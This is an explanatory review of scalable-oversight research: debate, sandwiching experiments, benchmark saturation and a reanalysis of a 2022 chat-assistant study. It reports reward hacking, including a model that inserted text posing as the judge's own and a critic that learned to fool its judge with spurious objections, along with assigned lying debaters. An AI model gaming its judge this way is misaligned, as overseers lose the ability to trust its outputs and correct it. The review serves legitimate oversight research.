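# Measuring progress on scalable oversight with human judges, AI debate and model assistance

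## Why oversight of stronger models is hard to test

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on the skills a task needs. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for a milder problem, which was the time supervision takes. A person could judge a cleaning robot's work by inspecting an office for a few hours, but nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused instead on the supervisor's ability, writing of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", which is the sense that matters here. The overseer can also be an AI system.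 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, but cautions that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman gave an example of why such oversight is needed. Suppose a new disease appears and a model proposes molecules worth testing as drugs. The model may have combined more of the literature than any chemist could, but its proposal is nearly useless if nobody can tell whether it is sound. Being unable to judge the model's output does more damage while developers are still training the model.

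### Training on judgments

Developers shape a language model partly by rewarding some of its outputs over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs. A second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict their ratings, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the rating instead of people. Neither method is strictly necessary when a program can check the work, as with code that must pass tests. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that training for tasks like creative writing or designing experiments still depends heavily on human labels and model ratings. Human labels are expensive, and developers typically collect them in advance, so they may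 describe outputs that the model no longer produces. AI labels are brittle, and a model in training can learn to exploit them.

Both methods teach a model to produce what its judge approves of. This is also what the developers want as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. When the judge can't, the model can earn more reward without doing the task any better, which is called reward hacking. In the 2016 paper's examples, a robot rewarded for seeing less mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain.

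Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising the expected score on the stand-in can never lower the expected true score. This condition is extremely strict. If a model can assign any probabilities to its possible outputs, an imperfect stand-in is unhackable only when either the stand-in or the true reward gives every output the same score. An imperfect judge is therefore almost always hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether training finds the hack.

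In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the only source of reward for correctness. Without debate, the reward kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. Among other things, the model had learned to insert commentary into its solutions that posed as the judge's own. Roughly 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training.

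Judges make some mistakes that are not caused by hacking. To account for these, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often the judge accepts outputs that are wrong according to the answer key, then subtracts the rate at the start of training. The difference is the amount that training added.

Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge does more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because accepting it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That seems correct when the wrong rejections are scattered, but it understates the harm when they are systematic. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge consistently doubts a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns the same bias and withholds correct answers it could otherwise give.

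### The missing answer key

The direct way to test an oversight method is to apply it to a task beyond the supervisor's ability and check the results, but researchers may have no correct answers to check them against. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that researchers want to know they are doing better on problems where they don't know what doing better would mean. If the correct answers are known, oversight is no longer needed. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own mathematics problems, where a developer could reward the model for matching the reference answers.

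To test oversight of stronger models, experimenters simulate it with questions whose answers they know but withhold from the judge. In this report, the judge is the weaker party, a person or a smaller model, whose verdict the experimenters score against the known answers. The judge receives help under fixed rules, called the protocol. The capability gap is the difference in skill or knowledge between the judge and the models it oversees. Experimenters can create this gap by choosing a person without specialist training as the judge, as in sandwiching experiments, where a model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who check the result. They can also use an older or smaller model as the judge, or create an information asymmetry by hiding from the judge a text that the stronger models can read.

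Researchers hope that a protocol that moves such a judge towards the truth when people can check the answer will also do so when nobody can. How far this hope is justified depends on how closely the staged gap resembles the real one. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that present systems differ from the future ones that motivate the work, so oversight techniques are often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" when tried today. Their test questions were multiple choice, a format common on the web, so the model had already had something like training on the task, whereas oversight matters most when a model is doing something unlike what it was trained for.

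According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. For now, nearly all the evidence comes from staged experiments.

### Debate as first proposed

The most studied protocol comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents receive a question, and each chooses its own answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning against a copy of itself. After training, a user can take the answer without running a debate.

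The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, an agent that opens with a falsehood should expect its opponent to expose it. Irving and colleagues hoped that play would then settle into an equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone, and that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in that equilibrium. They also hoped that ordinary training methods can find this equilibrium, and that agents trained this way are about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

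"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the agents think decides the question, not a full comparison of the two places. If both agents debate well, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

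A comparison with complexity theory shows how far this could go. If a fast checking procedure H replaces the human, H alone can settle only questions q that are easy to compute. If one agent may supply evidence x, H can settle any question for which some convincing x exists (∃x H(q, x)). These are the problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some claim x survives every rebuttal y. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow in proportion to the size of the question, optimal play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

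Counting primes is a concrete example. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If the upper limit has a hundred binary digits, this takes about a hundred rounds, even though the range contains far too many numbers for anyone to check one by one.

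Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who applies H without error. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues soon asked whether the central claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. A later difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which are false but persuasive and have a flaw that is very hard to pin down.

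### The pixel experiment

In 2018 language models could not yet debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures for the first test. They wanted agents that could reason better than the judge, but because they had none, they used agents that had more information than the judge.

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to name a digit from either six or four randomly chosen non-black pixels, then frozen. Training the judge and debaters together would have spoiled the test by feeding knowledge of the right answers into the game. Two debaters could see the whole image. The honest one declared the true digit and the liar declared another. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. A search procedure, rather than a trained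 model, chose each pixel after 10,000 simulated continuations. For every image, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded.

| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels, ten possible digits | Debate, digits declared first, two possible | Debate, no declaration, ten possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The abstract of the 2018 paper gives the first two columns, and part of the large jump between them comes from a change in the question. On random pixels the judge picks one digit out of ten, whereas in the debate with declared digits it compares only two, one of which is certain to be right. The last column is the fairer comparison, because there the judge chooses among all ten digits and any mistake counts as a win for the liar. Measured that way, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.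 The gain also depends on who starts. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, accuracy was 51.0%, hardly better than on random pixels.

Some gain remains even though an opponent chose half the pixels to mislead. This is real but narrow evidence for debate. Every revealed pixel was a true fact about the image, so a liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. The experiment also had no condition with a single adviser, which later studies call consultancy, so the results don't show how much the opponent contributed. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to the dark spot where an 8 would have had ink.

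The same researchers built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs, arguing in ordinary language and revealing one pixel each. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but the play was informal, and they left a proper experiment to others.

### Better verdicts or better models

The pixel experiment tested whether a judge reaches the right verdict when the models are fixed. Most later experiments do the same, running the protocol and counting how often the verdict matches the answer key. But the 2018 proposal was for a way of training models. Testing that requires rewarding a model according to the judge's verdicts, letting it change, and then grading its own answers. As Michael described the field in 2024, debate could help supervisors reach higher accuracy, but nobody had yet shown that the models themselves become more accurate, which is what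 researchers ultimately want. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats training studies as a separate and recent line of work.

Verdict tests take far fewer resources than training a model against the judge, but their results may not predict how that training turns out. A verdict test samples the outputs a model produces today, while training pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs too rare to appear in the sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the statistical version of this problem, which is that a reward model that fits the collected judgments well is not guaranteed to stay accurate once a model is optimised against it. The research group Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. A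 test on models that have not yet been trained against the judge would miss this change.

Scoring only the judge's verdicts could also miss improvements. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training, as the judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer than it could without a critic. The accuracy of the verdicts and the accuracy of the answers can also move in opposite directions within a single run. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton's group discusses, the model that proposed solutions became more accurate while the model that criticised them learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Judged by the verdicts alone, the protocol would have appeared to get worse even as the answers improved.

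## Sandwiching, an experiment with non-experts, a model and experts

In a 2021 post called *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to set up experiments in which a model is more capable than its human judges. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum, but by default it tended to imitate them. Nobody can write down a formula for good advice, so developers would have to train the model on people's judgments, and those people might know less medicine than the model.

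Cotra suggested practising on this problem by placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. She called this design sandwiching. Researchers would look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgments of the more capable one. For instance, people who can't program would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. Nobody had tested the design when Bowman and colleagues developed it further in 2022.

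### Roles, loops and the ban on expert help

The non-expert participants understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most or all of that skill or knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it. The expert evaluators have all the skill and knowledge the task requires and judge in good faith, so their supervision is the best that anyone could give the model.

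While the non-experts work, they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Nobody will have written a textbook for a task that only a superhuman model can do, so expert help would make the experiment easier than the situation it is supposed to imitate.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with Cotra's medical example. A group of people without clinical training tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. The model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated findings, debunked claims and uninformed social media posts. The group can't consult clinicians or the medical literature, but it can question the model in many ways. A reasonable first method is to accept an answer only if the model gives it consistently and supports it with consistent, sensible evidence.

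In the inner loop, the group revises its method until it is convinced that the model's advice is sound. Clinicians review the advice only after this, comparing the model with one that they have carefully supervised themselves. If they find, for example, that the group approved a debunked treatment, the researchers change the oversight method and run the inner loop again. Checking for consistency could easily miss such an error, because a model can repeat a popular mistake as consistently as a fact.

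These repetitions are the outer loop. It ends with a judgment of whether any method of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often the methods fail and how much harm the failures are likely to do. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks, without feedback from the outer loop. That feedback would not be available with a model that surpasses every expert.

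The non-experts decide when to stop, so the design tests their confidence as well as their accuracy. If their model gives good advice nine times out of ten but they believe its advice is always good, they have still failed in an important way.

### When a model is capable but misaligned

Sandwiching is only informative if the model could do the task. If it lacks the medical knowledge, no method of supervision will get good advice out of it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or putting good examples in the prompt, would make it perform well. A capable model is misaligned if it performs poorly when someone just asks it to do the task. A model can be misaligned in this sense without intending to mislead, as GPT-3 was when it imitated forum posters.

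The definition is practical, but it has no sharp boundary, because a better prompt can turn a "misaligned" model into a satisfactory one. People working with the model did much better than the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues treat this as a first sign of misalignment, though they acknowledge that their comparisons are weak evidence. People can also add reasoning that the model lacks, and the researchers chose one of their tasks partly because they expected participants to do so. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the missing performance the model was already capable of.

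### Two relaxations and what they cost

The full design requires non-experts who can retrain a model and experts who can evaluate every result. Bowman and colleagues relaxed both requirements for their first experiment.

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment could talk to the model but could not inspect its workings or fine-tune it. This narrowed the goal from a model that performs well by itself to the best answers a person could reach with its help. The restrictions exclude many possible oversight methods. Bowman and colleagues argue that success would still be nearly as strong evidence as success at the original goal, because developers could use the resulting answers to train the model. But the trained model may not be as good as those answers. Training changes the model, so the methods people learned for questioning the old one may not work on the new one.

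The other relaxation replaced the experts with answer labels, so that researchers could score a multiple-choice test from an existing key without any expert present. But they can't learn from the key how well the model would have performed under expert supervision, which is the comparison the full design requires, so it is harder to judge whether a result is good enough. Labels also limit the experiment to questions with one unambiguous answer, whereas Cotra wanted to study advice, research summaries and other work without a simple test of quality. Finally, scoring by labels gives every mistake the same weight, so a wrong drug dose loses as many points as a wrong date, even though the outer loop is supposed to establish how harmful the failures are.

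### What a task must provide

Bowman and colleagues set out to show that careful people do badly on the chosen tasks on their own, and that the same people do much better with the model's help. The design implies that the model must also make enough mistakes that a judge who simply copies it falls well short of the best possible score, and that the researchers must have a source of correct answers more reliable than the model.

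QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, shows how a time limit can create a gap. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read whole texts and write multiple-choice questions about them with four options each. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, including punctuation marks, and Bowman and colleagues put their length at about 5,000 words.

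Two groups of annotators then checked each question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three to five people read the whole text without a time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of the annotators agreed on an answer and most considered it clear and answerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. On about half of those, most of the timed readers chose the wrong answer.

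To estimate the ceiling, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 of the questions with no time limit. The majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, or 89.1% on the harder half. In the 2022 experiment, people working alone with five minutes per question averaged 49%, and the model scored 59% when asked directly. These results met all the conditions for sandwiching, with the model well below the ceiling.

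The experts in this setup, however, are ordinary readers with more time. The judge mostly lacks the relevant part of the story, which a model can often supply with a quotation. Even among the harder questions, annotators said that only 26.1% required a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, reused 202 of the questions after correcting or deleting some with annotation errors. It found that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most questions in QuALITY. The dataset is therefore better for testing whether judges can use evidence than whether they can follow reasoning beyond their training. Later debate experiments widened the gap between judge and expert by hiding the story from the judge.

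GPQA, a question set that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, comes closer to measuring a gap in understanding between non-experts and experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts, that a web search should not be able to answer. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, against 25% for guessing, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the right field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they identified themselves. The best model at the time scored 39%.

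The model scored between the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires, but in 2023 it was only five points above the non-experts, so they had little to learn from it. The experts' answers were also a less reliable reference than on QuALITY. If specialists miss about a quarter of the questions, even after discounting the mistakes they acknowledged, some of the answers in the key are hard for anyone else to confirm.

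The usual solution is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also means that the 65% is not an expert score for Diamond. The checkers' perfect score on Diamond doesn't show how a new expert would do either, because the subset includes only questions that both checkers got right.

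### How the upper layer disappears

Experts no longer clearly outperform models on GPQA questions. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), models needed only about a year to pass the expert range. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%, and two other models were within a point of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models.

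Current models also score above the expert estimate on MMLU, the set of exam questions that was the other dataset Bowman and colleagues used. That estimate, taken from published work, was that a committee of experts would score 90%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, put current models above 90%. The 2022 sandwiching setup would therefore no longer work on MMLU with a current model, because the experts would not be expected to outscore it.

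The answer key still exists, but it isn't enough to continue the experiment without the experts, because a judge who copies a model with 95.45% accuracy also scores 95.45%. That leaves only nine Diamond questions on which any oversight method could improve the result. A method that teaches people to trust the model blindly would score better than one that teaches them to check it and occasionally makes them reject a correct answer.

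Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at this level. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an independent audit that found the large majority of Diamond's questions valid, but even a few bad ones could account for much of the remaining error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert re-grading of models' work on leading benchmarks revealed both broken evaluations and near-saturation. When a strong model disagrees with the key, researchers may need experts to decide which is right, even though the key was supposed to replace those experts.

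### Weaker judges and harder questions

Researchers can restore the capability gap between judge and model by choosing a weaker judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in mathematics. But a weak judge can still score well by copying a strong model that is nearly always right, so the model also has to be wrong often enough to make copying a bad strategy.

Debate can supply the wrong answers because, as Bowman and colleagues note, a debater on the wrong side is under pressure to make the best case for it, so even a normally helpful model behaves like a capable, misaligned one. The same is true of market-making, a proposed relative of debate in which one model tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible at each turn. Researchers can therefore use questions that the model could answer correctly if asked directly. However, they have assigned the deception, and a model told to defend a wrong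 answer may argue differently from one that has learned through training to mislead its judge. Critique studies can also use work containing flaws that people have already marked.

A more obvious response is to find harder questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines GPQA with SuperGPQA and with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. The paper reports that top models scored at most 63.56% on SuperGPQA as of late 2025, and that frontier models scored about 20–40% on Humanity's Last Exam. It keeps only the questions on which two expert models disagreed, which leaves 620 instances across two pairs of models.

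The filter is a clever way to get more use out of a nearly saturated test. If two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so the judge can't succeed by trusting both. But the filter also favors ambiguous questions and questions with errors in the answer key, and it removes every question on which both models make the same mistake. Those shared mistakes may be the most dangerous for an overseer, because nothing in the models' answers reveals them.

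Harder questions also don't stay hard for long. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that where models have caught up with an expert baseline, they have repeatedly gone from well below it to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. Models could easily catch up with an experiment's experts between the pilot study and publication. Fewer people can check the answer key each time the questions get harder, too.

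Experts seem to keep their lead longer on tasks that depend on judgment. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on decisions that European executives face and found that qualified people still did much better. Even the strongest models solved barely half of the easiest questions. But the direct comparison with people covers only 33 questions, and scoring the answers requires expert evaluators instead of an answer key. This kind of test is closer to Cotra's original proposal than another multiple-choice test, but slower and more expensive to run.

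Cotra had considered what to do once no human group is better than the model. One idea was to give experts and non-experts the same assistance and see whether the non-experts could train a model as good as the experts' model. Another was to use outcomes that become known later. For example, researchers could compare a stock-picking model trained on analysts' judgments with one trained on what the prices later did. The first idea tests whether expertise still makes a difference once everyone has help, but both groups could miss the same errors. The second needs tasks whose outcomes people can eventually observe and trust.

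### A sandwich built on intent

In some tasks, the model lacks information about what the user wants. The discussion of Cotra's post included the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law, but neither knows both. An owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract than the two of them working together. The example was meant to show that sandwiching is hard, since people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution. But it also suggests a kind of task that won't stop being useful for sandwiching just because models learn more facts.

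*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of sandwiching to software development. Users describe a website in ordinary language and leave the technical work to a model. Checking a whole program takes a lot of work, so the researchers evaluated the requirements document, which sets out what the website should do before anyone builds it.

They collected the components of real websites and had language models write a requirements document for each one. This document was hidden from the system and stood for the user's true intent. The user opened with a vague request, such as a site for sharing recipes, and the system divided the project into a tree of smaller decisions under five headings. At each branch it asked the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user could also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarised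 each set of answers, revised the remaining questions accordingly and finally wrote its own requirements document. The score was the share of requirements in the hidden document that the new one satisfied.

Zhou and colleagues ran 37 test cases with simulated users. They compared their method with coding tools that asked no questions and with an ordinary free-form conversation:

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of questions |
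|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract is the relative gain for Gemini over free-form conversation. Conversation was an unusually weak baseline there because it did worse than asking nothing. Against the coding tool, the gain was 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The tree of questions did best in all three rows, but its advantage depends heavily on the model and the baseline.

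The gains may carry over to finished websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents, and a model judged which requirements each site met. Sites built from documents based on the tree of questions met 65.6% of the requirements, compared with 33.8% for sites built from documents written without interaction. The score counts only the requirements that a document or site meets, so it doesn't directly penalize features the user never wanted.

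Models also filled most of the human roles. DeepSeek-R1 simulated the non-expert user, and a Qwen model replaced the expert evaluator in the main comparison. In a check on 272 examples, the simulated user agreed with human annotators 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement among the annotators. Three candidate evaluator models agreed with one another in roughly 87–90% of cases, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Only one hired non-expert tried the system, on ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how other users would do.

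The 2022 experiment used a fixed model, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained the model that asks the questions. One version earned its reward only from the simulated user and lost points whenever the user answered "don't care". Its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Another version was also rewarded for matching the hidden requirements, and it reached 0.559. That larger gain came from the expert's information, which the original design withholds until the attempt is over, so the first version's gain of 0.009 is a fairer measure of what the non-expert's supervision achieved.

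## The 2022 chat-assistant experiment and its reanalysis

For the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues used about the simplest protocol possible, in which a person chats with a language model about a multiple-choice question and then chooses an answer. They called this a trivial baseline and didn't expect it to be the most fruitful approach in the long run. Even so, people with the assistant scored well above both the assistant alone and people working alone. A later reanalysis of the transcripts raised the question of what the people had contributed.

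### The assistant, the people and the questions

The assistant was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. The data-labelling company Surge AI hired ten people, five to work on exam questions from MMLU and five on stories from QuALITY. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They still seem to have taken the work seriously, since each sent the researchers several pages of questions and comments.

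Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little to read a whole story, which usually takes 15 to 30 minutes. The assistant had the full text. MMLU had no time limit. The interface didn't pass the question to the assistant, so people had to decide what to ask. They could press a reset button, which cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it on the screen. This was useful because after making a mistake, the assistant tended to keep its later replies consistent with it. With each answer, people chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to certain.

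The interface then revealed the correct answer. Nobody could do this in real oversight, but Bowman and colleagues wanted participants to try a wide range of tactics and find out which worked. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught participants much about the subject matter. Between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7%, and three of the eight people in the final results didn't improve at all. Any benefit from practice would also have favoured the unaided condition, which came after the assisted one. But the feedback did show participants how often the assistant was right, and on what kinds of question, which is useful for deciding when to trust it.

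The results leave out one person from each group of five. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, while the remaining four in each group averaged 57% and 49%. Including the two would have raised these averages to about 63% and 57%. Both also did better alone than the others did, on average, with the assistant. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Both beat the model's best score, so they weren't non-experts in the sense that sandwiching requires. Removing them is therefore defensible, but it makes cases where the assistant fails to help harder to observe.

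### Scores and confidence

The researchers tested the model without a person in several ways. They asked it questions directly and, for MMLU, also tried putting five solved examples in the prompt. In the strongest condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version a reward model selected. For MMLU, this prompt also included the five examples. The model's scores come from the full validation sets, while the people's scores come from samples of 100 questions.

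| Condition | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model with five examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
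| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |

People with the assistant beat the best model condition by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat people working alone by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. All eight participants scored above 71% with the assistant, so the gain wasn't due to one or two strong performers. The best results were still below the ceilings of 90% for MMLU and 93.5% for QuALITY.

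Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between people's stated confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level of confidence. The assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. This improved calibration on QuALITY, because people working alone had been underconfident. On MMLU they had been fairly well calibrated alone, and the assistant doubled their calibration error.

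The weighted vote multiplies the probabilities that the four people gave each option and picks the option with the highest product. On MMLU, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions and got about 16 of them wrong. On QuALITY, it did so on 89 questions and got about 11 of them wrong. The MMLU result is particularly bad for oversight because answers at maximum confidence were 81% accurate, compared with 78% for all answers, so the vote's confidence barely helped in deciding which answers to trust. Multiplying probabilities makes most sense when people have reached their views independently, but these four had all consulted the same model.

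Bowman and colleagues printed the transcript of one participant's confident mistake. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two co-authors. The participant put separate true-or-false claims to the assistant in fresh conversations, a sensible way to look for contradictions. In one, the assistant said that democratic leadership was the most productive, with authoritarian leadership in the middle. In another, it ranked "participative" leadership first and called the authoritarian style the least effective. These replies contradicted each other, but neither ranked authoritarian leadership first, which was the correct answer. The participant chose democratic.

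### How people questioned the assistant

On MMLU, people learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and to be especially wary of its arithmetic. They found it useful to ask for definitions and specific facts before asking for the answer. One participant wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Gagan Bansal and others, who found that people working with an AI system do worse if it gives its answer before they have tried the problem.

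One published transcript shows a participant combining several tactics. The question described a deed limiting how a buyer could subdivide farmland, and asked which legal term applied. The participant first asked about the restriction without mentioning the four options. After a reset, they had the assistant define the options and say which one fitted. After another reset, they gave it the whole scenario and all four options. The assistant correctly settled on "negative covenant".

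People also asked the assistant to show its steps and corrected it when they noticed an error. It usually accepted corrections, which helped when the person was right, but it accepted a person's misunderstandings just as readily.

On QuALITY, participants used the assistant mainly as a search tool. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for that quotation in the story. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that led them to the right passage. The assistant was less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or draw conclusions from very weak evidence.

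Some of these tactics came from the participants' instructions, which recommended asking for quotations, resetting the assistant and asking it very precise questions. The instructions also warned that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right. Participants said the tactics helped, but they weren't assigned to use or avoid particular tactics, so their reports can't show how much each one contributed to the score.

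Bowman and colleagues said the protocol wasn't ready for high-stakes use. The format was artificial, there were no expert evaluators, and chat elicits only what the model outputs when asked. The model may contain more information than that, and finding out might require other incentives or inspecting its internal workings. Revealing the answers to participants had also removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, recognising without feedback when a method is reliable enough to use. For later studies, they planned to let people practise on a different task instead.

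### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the assistant had helped people succeed. If so, one might expect better answers after more questioning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Confirmation Bias*, using the original transcripts and those from a replication that Bowman's group had run with a stronger model. Their extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives the full figures for both sets of transcripts, counting only the messages the person sent.

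| Transcripts | Messages, right answers | Messages, wrong answers | Odds of being right, per extra message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | 7% lower |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | 15% lower |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | no significant change |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | no significant change |

On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. In the original data, people were most accurate when they sent the assistant no messages. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation at least once.

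Recchia and colleagues propose that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who did this could beat both the model and their own unaided score without judging whether the model's arguments were any good, as long as they knew different things from the model. The strategy would have helped much less on QuALITY, because people couldn't know the answers in advance and had no time to read the whole story. Recchia and colleagues think this probably explains why the pattern was missing there.

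The proposal is plausible, but the message counts are weak evidence for it. People would send more messages about harder questions, and get more of them wrong, even if every message helped a little. The significance tests also treated 399 MMLU conversations as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. The replication makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of sending more messages from the effect of question difficulty.

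The message counts also rule out the simplest version of the strategy, in which participants would need no messages for questions they could answer themselves and only one to get the model's answer to each of the others. Participants sent more than four messages on average, even when they answered correctly. If they deferred, they often did so after a long conversation. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference "may explain some" of the gains.

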